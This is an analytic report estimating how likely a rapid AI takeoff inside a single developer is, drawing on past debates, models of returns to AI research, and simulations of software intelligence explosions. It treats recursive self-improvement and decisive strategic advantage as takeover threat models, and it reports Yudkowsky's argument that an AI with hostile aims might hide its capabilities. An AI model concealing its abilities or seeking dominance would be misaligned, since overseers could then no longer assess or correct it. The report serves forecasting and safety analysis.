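# How confidently a centralised rapid AI takeoff can be ruled out

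## The claim and the debate behind it

A centralised rapid AI takeoff is a hypothetical event in which one organisation's AI systems improve so quickly that no other developer keeps up. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued about versions of it since the 1960s. How likely such a takeoff is affects how people should prepare for advanced AI. If one developer ends up far ahead, the outcome depends mostly on whether its system does what its makers intended. The way different systems interact matters at least as much if many developers advance together.

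A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect this period to be short usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Writers use "fast" and "slow" for very different lengths of time, so in this report a takeoff is rapid if at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, happens in one year or less. It is centralised if it happens inside one company or one state-run project and no rival has comparable systems when the fast phase ends.

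Three years of progress in one year is a much weaker requirement for a rapid takeoff than most of the older writing had in mind. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute (the computing power used in training, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms) had been growing tenfold a year. A rapid takeoff would then mean thousandfold growth in twelve months. That is enormous, but it leaves time for company boards to meet, the press to report and perhaps legislators to pass a law or two.

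A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. It is a possible result of a centralised takeoff but not part of the definition, because a company could be ahead of all other AI developers and still be subject to a government with an army.

### How the argument developed

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to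 tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later retellings often omit. Good favoured building one, and the paper's abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. He also guessed there that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that has held up well.

Good's argument has two gaps. He didn't specify how much better each new machine would be, or how soon it would arrive. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, machines can keep improving themselves but at a slowing pace. He also didn't say who would have the machine. An intelligence explosion could happen across many laboratories that publish their results, or within a single laboratory that has stopped publishing.

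The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated both gaps on a shared blog, mostly in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", which they called "foom". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and the resulting system would quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Hanson objected to "local", though Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast".

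Hanson introduced the subject with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this firm had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed. UberTool is still a good illustration of what a centralised takeoff requires, partly because it doesn't involve AI, only a strong feedback loop and a company that keeps the main improvements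 to itself.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was far too weak, because better tools left the toolmakers' brains unchanged. Throughout history, whatever made the improvements had itself stayed nearly constant. Natural selection produced cleverer animals, but they hardly ever improved natural selection, and people built up science with the same brains that had invented farming. An AI that can rewrite its own cognitive algorithms can improve the very thing that makes the improvements.

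Yudkowsky used bond interest to illustrate why a future with a feedback loop need not continue the trends of a past without one. If a bondholder spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = m·t. If the bondholder reinvests it, returns grow at a rate proportional to what has already built up, dy/dt = m·y, which gives an exponential curve, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky did not think that any such equation could describe a real self-improving AI.

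The second analogy came from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, each neutron leads to k further neutrons on average. If k is 0.9994, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.0006, the reaction grows until something stops it. A very small difference in design therefore determines whether a pile of uranium stays warm or explodes. Economists now use the returns parameter r to try to estimate whether AI research has a similar threshold and which side of it the field is on.

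Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that improvements would not get steadily harder to find. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size. Natural selection, with roughly constant pressure and no insight, seems to have produced human intelligence without meeting a barrier. This is real evidence, but it comes from one lineage and concerns the difficulty of reaching the human level, while the foom claim is about progress beyond it.

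Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be local because AI projects would differ too much internally to share improvements, which was a fair description of the field in 2008. Each project's gains would then compound within that project. Hanson expected developers to adopt common standards and trade what their systems had learned, so the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

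Hanson took the possibility of dramatic change seriously, though people often remember otherwise. Hanson wrote that historical trends were a reason to watch for a transition of several years, sometime in the following century, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. Hanson called locality the "real sticking point". Yudkowsky had a good reply about safety, which was that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that they will not collectively race ahead of humans, so ruling out a centralised takeoff does not rule out a dangerous one.

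The subject's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter on speed from the researcher Katja Grace's online reading group, sets out the scheme. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). After a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so every gain adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that nobody could rule out a slow one.

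Grace doubted this, and a worked example in the guide shows why. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own staff search the web for perhaps 0.5% of their working hours, so they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times sooner. This feedback loop is far too weak to matter. To reach the crossover, a project would have to supply most of what it needs to improve itself. Attracting more interest and money, as every promising technology does, would not be enough. Grace also noticed that developers would probably use up several of the easy gains on Bostrom's list, such as letting the machine read the whole internet or buying it more hardware, before reaching human level, as the builders of language models did.

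Bostrom also asked how many powers would remain after a takeoff. He called a single dominant decision-maker a "singleton" and a world with several "multipolar". Much depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom holds that a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before any other would have a decisive strategic advantage, and that exponential growth after the crossover makes such an advantage more likely even if the takeoff is not fast.

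Readers debated such an advantage in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year of the atom bomb. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace thought the example plausible for a country that was already a large fraction of the world, but not for any small group inside the bomb project.

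In the same thread, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed that a very fast change could give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if it took everyone else by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

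Four years later, Christiano (2018) wrote what became the standard case for a continuous takeoff, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself, so before anyone has incredibly capable AI, somebody will have merely very capable AI that is already transforming the world. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years.

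*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 account of the argument that followed, presents both sides. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the chimpanzee. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a fairly small amount of biological design, yet humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees made no partial progress towards it. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy and hugely valuable change could go unused for millions of years. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, he argued, so they would find such a change early. Yudkowsky replied that regulators might keep weaker systems out of the economy, so that no four-year doubling appears, and that an AI with hostile aims might hide its capabilities. He also argued that a feedback loop near its threshold can go from mediocre to explosive very quickly.

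Christiano is more convincing about the chimpanzees, since it is hard to imagine a company ignoring a tenfold improvement to its product. The reply about feedback loops is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone having left an improvement unused. The debate did not leave the gradualists anywhere near certain. According to the same account, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his slow-takeoff test a 69% chance of coming true, about four points lower than before the debate.

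### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a centralised rapid takeoff is absurd, and people who say that it is likely, are often talking about different events. At least three are in circulation:

1. A small team, or a single machine, goes from unremarkable to unstoppable in hours or weeks. This is Yudkowsky's claim of 2008.
2. One large company, already at or near the front, automates its own research and within a year has systems that no rival can match.
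3. One country's developers, taken together, leave those of every other country behind over a few years.

This report is mainly about the second. The third counts as centralised only if the government pools the work into one project, and as rapid only if progress is fast enough. It still matters because Grace's remark about the atom bomb applies to it. A country already has territory, industry and an army, so it needs a much smaller technical lead than a company does to dominate others.

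If each version is read as an upper limit on size and duration ("a team of any size up to a large company, in any time up to a year"), the first version implies the second, and the second implies the third. The probabilities therefore cannot fall from the first to the third, and a proof that the first is impossible would not limit the probability of the second.

Most of the evidence since 2008 counts against a small team causing a local takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the predictions in the debate some fifteen years on, finds Hanson a little ahead overall. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before computer emulations of human brains, and right to dismiss Cyc, a giant hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising. But Hanson did better on the questions most relevant to a local takeoff.

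Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996. But the major AI advances from 2012 onwards came from running fairly old methods on more and more computing power, so an AI developed in a basement would first have to gain access to a data centre.

A company that owns data centres does not have this problem. The finding that makes a basement takeoff implausible slightly favours the second version, if anything, because it narrows the field to a few organisations that can afford to compete. The absence of a burst of insight is not much of an obstacle to the second version either. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world in weeks. A large company that wants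 to make three years of progress in one needs only the ordinary stream of modest improvements to arrive three times as fast.

One part of the scoring still applies. Yudkowsky expected improvements made in one project to be nearly useless in another, but developers converged on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer, so an improvement found in one laboratory usually works in others. This makes catching up easier for everyone, including a large company's rivals. How much easier depends on whether rivals learn of the leader's improvements, and a history of openly published research is weak evidence about a firm that has stopped publishing.

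Christiano's case for continuity also counts less against the second version than it might seem to, because continuous progress can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep to ski down. Davidson's model has no jumps, yet in it AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

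A simple calculation shows how steady growth can look sudden. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Human output stays constant at 1. Four years before AI output equals human output, AI adds about 0.01, which hardly anyone looking at national accounts would notice. Total output then grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third and 50% in the fourth, and doubles in the fifth. Over the four years before that final doubling, the economy grows from 1.01 to 2. This is just short of doubling, so the process fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. With slightly different numbers it would pass, but life during those years would feel the same.

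Christiano's test therefore concerns the order in which the world economy passes certain growth rates, while the definition of "rapid" used here concerns how much AI research gets done in a year, perhaps inside a single building and before customers have seen any of it. A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test and rapid by this definition. AI Impacts, a research group that compared Bostrom's definitions with Christiano's, noted that the criteria for a takeoff having happened at all are generally ambiguous. Some of the old disagreement about speed is probably due only to this ambiguity.

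### Splitting the probability

Three things have to happen for the second version to come true, and it is easier to estimate them one at a time:

P(centralised rapid takeoff) = P(A) × P(F given A) × P(C given A and F)

A is the event that AI comes to do nearly all AI research within some chosen period. F is the event that at least three years' worth of progress follows in one year or less. C is the event that one developer is alone in the lead when this fast phase ends.

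The older arguments fit this scheme fairly well. Good argued from something like A to something like F and did not address C. Yudkowsky affirmed all three in an extreme form. Hanson expected a great acceleration of the whole economy and disputed C. Christiano's essay is mostly about what the world looks like on the way to A. He argued that before AI can do all of the research, it will do a third of it, then two thirds, and people will see this happening. Yudkowsky suspected that research does not divide up like that, and that only a fully general system could do a large share of the work. The 2022 account of their debate includes the reply that in some laboratories the interns already do much of the work and still need the professor for the hard parts.

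Any probability given for the event needs an explicit time period. Someone who gives it 3% before 2030 and someone who gives it 30% this century may disagree only about when A will happen, or may not disagree at all.

The third factor is the chance that one developer will be alone in front, given that AI already does the research and progress has already become very fast. Faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If two developers are six months apart on the same exponential path and capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Anyone who estimates P(C) from today's close competition between laboratories and uses it unchanged as the third factor will get too low an answer, unless something about the fast phase also helps the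 followers.

The formula above leaves out one route to a rapid takeoff, in effect treating its contribution as zero. A single human insight or a sudden surplus of hardware might make progress explode before AI does most of the research. Bostrom took such possibilities seriously. Grace objects that developers will already have used every easy source of improvement they can find, which is a reason to think this route adds little.

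"Ruled out" could mean a probability below 10%, below 1% or below 0.1%. In ordinary speech, an event with a 9% probability is unlikely but not ruled out, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. Below 1%, a planner with a limited budget could reasonably spend most of it on other things, though perhaps not all of it if the loss would be very large and permanent. Below 0.1%, nearly everyone would leave the event out of their plans.

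The formula shows how low the factors must be to meet each threshold. If the three factors were equal, each would have to be below about 46% to bring the product under 10%, below about 21.5% to bring it under 1%, and below 10% to bring it under 0.1%. Usually the factors are unequal. Someone who puts A at 90% and F given A at 50% would have to put C below about 22% to bring the product under 10%, below about 2% to bring it under 1%, and below about one in 450 to bring it under 0.1%.

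At very low probabilities, the chance that the argument is wrong limits how confidently a centralised rapid takeoff can be ruled out. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that seems to rule it out completely, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a mistake and, if it does, a 20% chance of such a takeoff. The sceptic's overall probability is then 1%.

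## Estimating whether AI self-improvement would keep accelerating

P(F given A), the chance of rapid progress once AI does nearly all AI research, depends partly on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Good left open. Researchers in most fields make the easier discoveries first, and AI research is unlikely to be an exception. Progress will keep speeding up only if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

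Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speeds double every two years and AI takes over the work of doubling them. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite at the end of the fourth year. But as Ord points out, chip makers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep the doublings coming, which the model leaves out.

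Solomonoff's loop also depends on chip factories, which take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) emphasises that better software, by contrast, can be used for further research almost immediately. Much of the recent work therefore holds the stock of chips fixed and examines whether better algorithms and data alone could produce accelerating progress, known as a software intelligence explosion.

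### The feedback loop and its threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers finish the second in three months, and four researchers finish the third in four and a half. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and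 software becomes infinitely good after eight months.

Ideas get harder to find whether progress accelerates or slows. Each time software doubles, the research workforce doubles too, so progress accelerates if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows if it grows by more. The returns parameter r measures this as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 1, the difficulty and the workforce grow at the same rate, so software improves exponentially at a steady pace.

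The same threshold comes out of a standard equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dS/dt = a · L^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is the amount of research labour, and a is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many people working at once get twice as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

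While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it on fixed chips, L is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research labour. Substituting S for L and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt)/S = k · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves, whereas a smaller λ makes the growth rate fall. In this notation r = λ/β, so the growth rate rises exactly when r is above 1.

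Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), this factor is 2^(1/r − 1).

If the first doubling takes one month and the pace is constant within each doubling, ten doublings take about 6.3 months at r = 1.2, 10 months at r = 1, and 24.6 months at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. The table also covers faster and slower first doublings.

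| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for ten doublings, if the first takes half a month | If it takes one month | If it takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 49.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |

Ten doublings multiply software by about a thousand. If each doubling also doubles effective compute, ten of them equal three years of progress at tenfold growth a year. A takeoff with r = 0.8 and a first doubling that takes half a month narrowly fails to count as rapid, and so does one with r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes two months. The starting speed therefore matters at least as much as whether r is above 1, although most of the debate has been about r.

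Penalties for parallel work make r matter even less over ten doublings. Suppose λ is 0.3, so that doubling the workforce speeds research up by only 23%, and the first doubling still takes a month. Ten doublings then take 8.6 months at r = 1.2 and 12.8 months at r = 0.8.

Taken literally, the equation implies that software becomes infinite in finite time whenever r is above 1. At r = 1.2, with a one-month first doubling and λ = 1, this happens after about nine months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. He points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while a real loop has steps. AI has to find an improvement and build it into a new system, and that system has to start work. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time", and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks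 that very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle into a very fast exponential once the generation time stopped falling, and eventually level off.

This is a good argument against infinities but a weak one against rapid takeoff. As Ord notes, a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year, even without further acceleration. He also shows that measurements over a limited range can't determine what happens later unless one assumes the form of the equation. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but it would never reach a vertical asymptote if it kept rising by 10 percentage points a month.

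### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has observed AI doing all of AI research, so estimates of r are based on data from human research. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research labour must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Under Jones's equation, r then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer an explosion from history, on the reasoning that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the inputs to research, the loop should explode once AI does the research.

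Eth and Davidson also estimate r for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution, which seems right, since most programmers do not invent algorithms.

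Their best data are on image recognition. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated an r of 1.4 for it, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r because the efficiency data understate progress in two ways. The data miss most of the gains developers make after the main training run, through fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools. The data also exclude new abilities, which have increased AI's usefulness more than lower running costs have. Correcting for each might double r, so Eth and Davidson's best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4. They lower this range to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware is fixed, because the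 historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden make these adjustments in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with an r of 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training produces more capable AI as well as more copies of it. Improvements made after training raise r to 4. Less growth in computing power for experiments lowers it to 3. With fixed hardware, researchers also can no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale, which lowers r to 1.7. Returns should also get worse between now and full automation, which lowers r to 1.2.

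The final figure is close to the starting one only because several large guesses nearly cancel out, so an r of 1.2 is weak evidence that the true value is above 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also worked on this at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that the data cannot support much more than that. They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. All three central estimates were above 1, with language models highest, but the ranges were wide and overall included values both above and below 1.

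They then tried a different measure of research effort for language models, based on OpenAI, whose spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and whose staff had grown about 2.3-fold. Software had become about three times as efficient each year. Weighting compute at two thirds of research effort gives an r of about 0.96, so changing the measure of effort alone moves the estimate across the threshold.

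Both measures miss relevant research. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only what happens inside companies leaves out academic research. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. They also worried about using Jones's equation at all. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but here it has to describe a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude. It has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Its input is also the number of researchers, but an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from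 2019, might achieve very little, and most people who talk about an intelligence explosion have in mind AIs that get smarter.

The largest disagreement is about how to treat fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that under a simple assumption about how labour and compute combine, holding compute constant divides r by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden's two reductions for fixed hardware amount to dividing by about 2.4. Replacing only these reductions with Ho and Whitfill's factor of three lowers Davidson and Houlden's final figure from 1.2 to about 0.9, which changes the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

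Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to get better evidence:

- Train models with older and newer algorithms and datasets under controlled conditions, to find out how much software progress is really progress in data. If most of it is, they would think an explosion less likely.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of compute for big experiments matters less.

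The last experiment is expensive because testing an idea at the largest scale requires a training run of that size. Only a few companies can afford one, and they have little reason to publish the results.

### How much progress would fit into one year

An estimate of r describes the shape of the curve but not how much progress happens in a year, so Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate that. It begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The stock of chips stays constant from then on. The simulation draws values at random from the ranges below, calculates how software improves over time for each draw, and counts how often various amounts of progress occur.

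| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for parallel work (in place of λ) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 41%, three years of progress took four months or less. In 18%, at least ten years of progress happened within one year. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers.

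"Three years of progress" means progress from all sources at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone has to make six years of software progress in one year. Their 57% is a direct estimate of P(F given A) if A arrives with roughly 900 times the labour.

One can see where the 57% comes from without running the simulation. Suppose software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there. Making three years of progress in one year would then require an initial speed-up of at least 6. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speed-up evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 2 and 32, and 60% of that range lies above 6. Making ten years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 20, and 17% of the range lies above that.

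These figures are almost the same as the full simulation's results. Over a full year, the runs in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows down roughly cancel out, so the headline number mostly reflects the guess about the initial speed-up. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. At a constant pace, only 21% of the range would give three years of progress in four months, about half the simulation's figure.

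In the middle case, progress doesn't accelerate much. The value of r starts at 1.2 and falls to zero over eleven years' worth of progress, so it drops below 1 after less than two years' worth. Progress then slows, though from a very high speed.

The guess about the initial speed-up therefore deserves the closest look, and the evidence for it is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress overall. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20, and the average corresponds to a speed-up of about 10 for software alone. When the same people estimated the separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and better choice of experiments, the total came to about 28. Another group of researchers said they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, and forecasters inferred a speed-up of 21 from this. A simple economic model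 gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8, lower than all four estimates, because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

That choice is cautious given the sources, but they are mostly the opinions of people imagining a situation nobody has been in. Halving every speed-up in the range would lower the result of the constant-pace calculation from 60% to 35%.

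Critics have objected that the ranges are too narrow, especially the one for room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden set that range by guessing how far AI training could surpass learning in the human brain. They allow a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, and up to 300 for better data. Known physical limits would permit much larger factors, and the argument doesn't rule them out. Davidson conceded that this part was especially speculative, and reran the simulation with the upper limit raised from ten to sixteen orders of magnitude beyond the brain. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the probability of fifteen years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

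The probability of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. Three years of progress is far below even the lowest limit in the range, so the choice of limit makes little difference. The criticism is correct, but it affects how extreme a takeoff could become, not whether one would be rapid by the definition used here.

Davidson and Houlden also tested two variations. In the first, developers have to use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, so that training keeps up with the rest of research. In the second, AI speeds research up gradually before it can do all of it. The probability of three years of progress in one year stayed between 56% and 59%. The gradual version raised the probability of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, mainly because the speed-up starts earlier, when more easy improvements are left.

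### Whether the loop already sustains itself

All of these estimates concern a time when AI does the research. The economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors looked at the loop as it stood in 2026, with humans still in it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as faster and faster progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. They derive a condition for it from three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

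(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The product measures the strength of the whole loop. More efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes software more efficient. If a 1% improvement in software leads, through this loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%, each round of improvement is bigger than the last.

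The return to research works like r, except that "effort" now includes compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Doubling effective compute has raised the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

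Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. For AI self-improvement to sustain itself, replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the highest survey estimate is that engineers became four times as productive over that span, a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. They conclude that the self-improvement loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

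A gain of 9% per point gives the loop a strength of just under 0.6. If the elasticities stayed constant, a loop of that strength would eventually more than double the progress produced by outside growth in research effort, but progress would stop accelerating once the outside inputs stopped growing.

Other figures in the same paper could overturn this conclusion. The threefold growth in software efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only the main training phase. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic progress together. With research effort still growing threefold, this would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, below the survey's 9%. But if the true productivity gain was twofold rather than fourfold, each point was worth only about 4%, which is too little for self-improvement to keep accelerating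 under either estimate of software progress.

The 9% is also an average over sixteen points, and recent points were probably worth more than early ones. If half of the fourfold gain came from the last four points, each of those was worth about 17%, which is above even the higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

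A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI keeps making only one of them cheaper. Total cost can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where success is easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while broader abilities lagged.

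Feedback loops outside software could also keep acceleration going. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and AI can also help design the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if all these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A value of r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. But this route depends on chip makers and paying customers, so it would probably be slower and more visible to rivals than one inside a laboratory.

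### What the estimates imply for P(F given A)

The loop fell short of sustaining itself in 2026, but this is only weak evidence about F given A. The weakest part of the loop is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable. That response should grow as AI takes over more of the research, so the 9% figure will be out of date by the time A happens.

The constant-pace calculation puts the probability of three years of progress in one year at roughly 35% to 67%. With Davidson and Houlden's speed-ups and no new chips, it is about 60%. If the supply of chips keeps growing at its recent pace, hardware contributes half a year of progress, so the speed-up needed from software falls from 6 to 5 and the probability rises to about 67%. Halving the speed-ups lowers these probabilities to 35% and 42%. Because r is uncertain, the true probabilities could be higher or lower.

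The 900-fold increase in labour may not be available on the first day. Eth and Davidson note that the first AI able to do all of the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the computation needed to fall quickly, so F could begin some months after A, which the definition allows.

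A P(F given A) of about one third to two thirds therefore seems reasonable, if the researchers' guesses about speed-up allow enough for shortages of compute, data and human labour. Those guesses would have to be badly wrong for the probability to fall below 10%. If the spread of uncertainty stayed the same, the middle estimate of the speed-up would have to be about 2, meaning that 900 times as much research labour would only double the pace of software progress.

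## Testing the bottlenecks that might stop it

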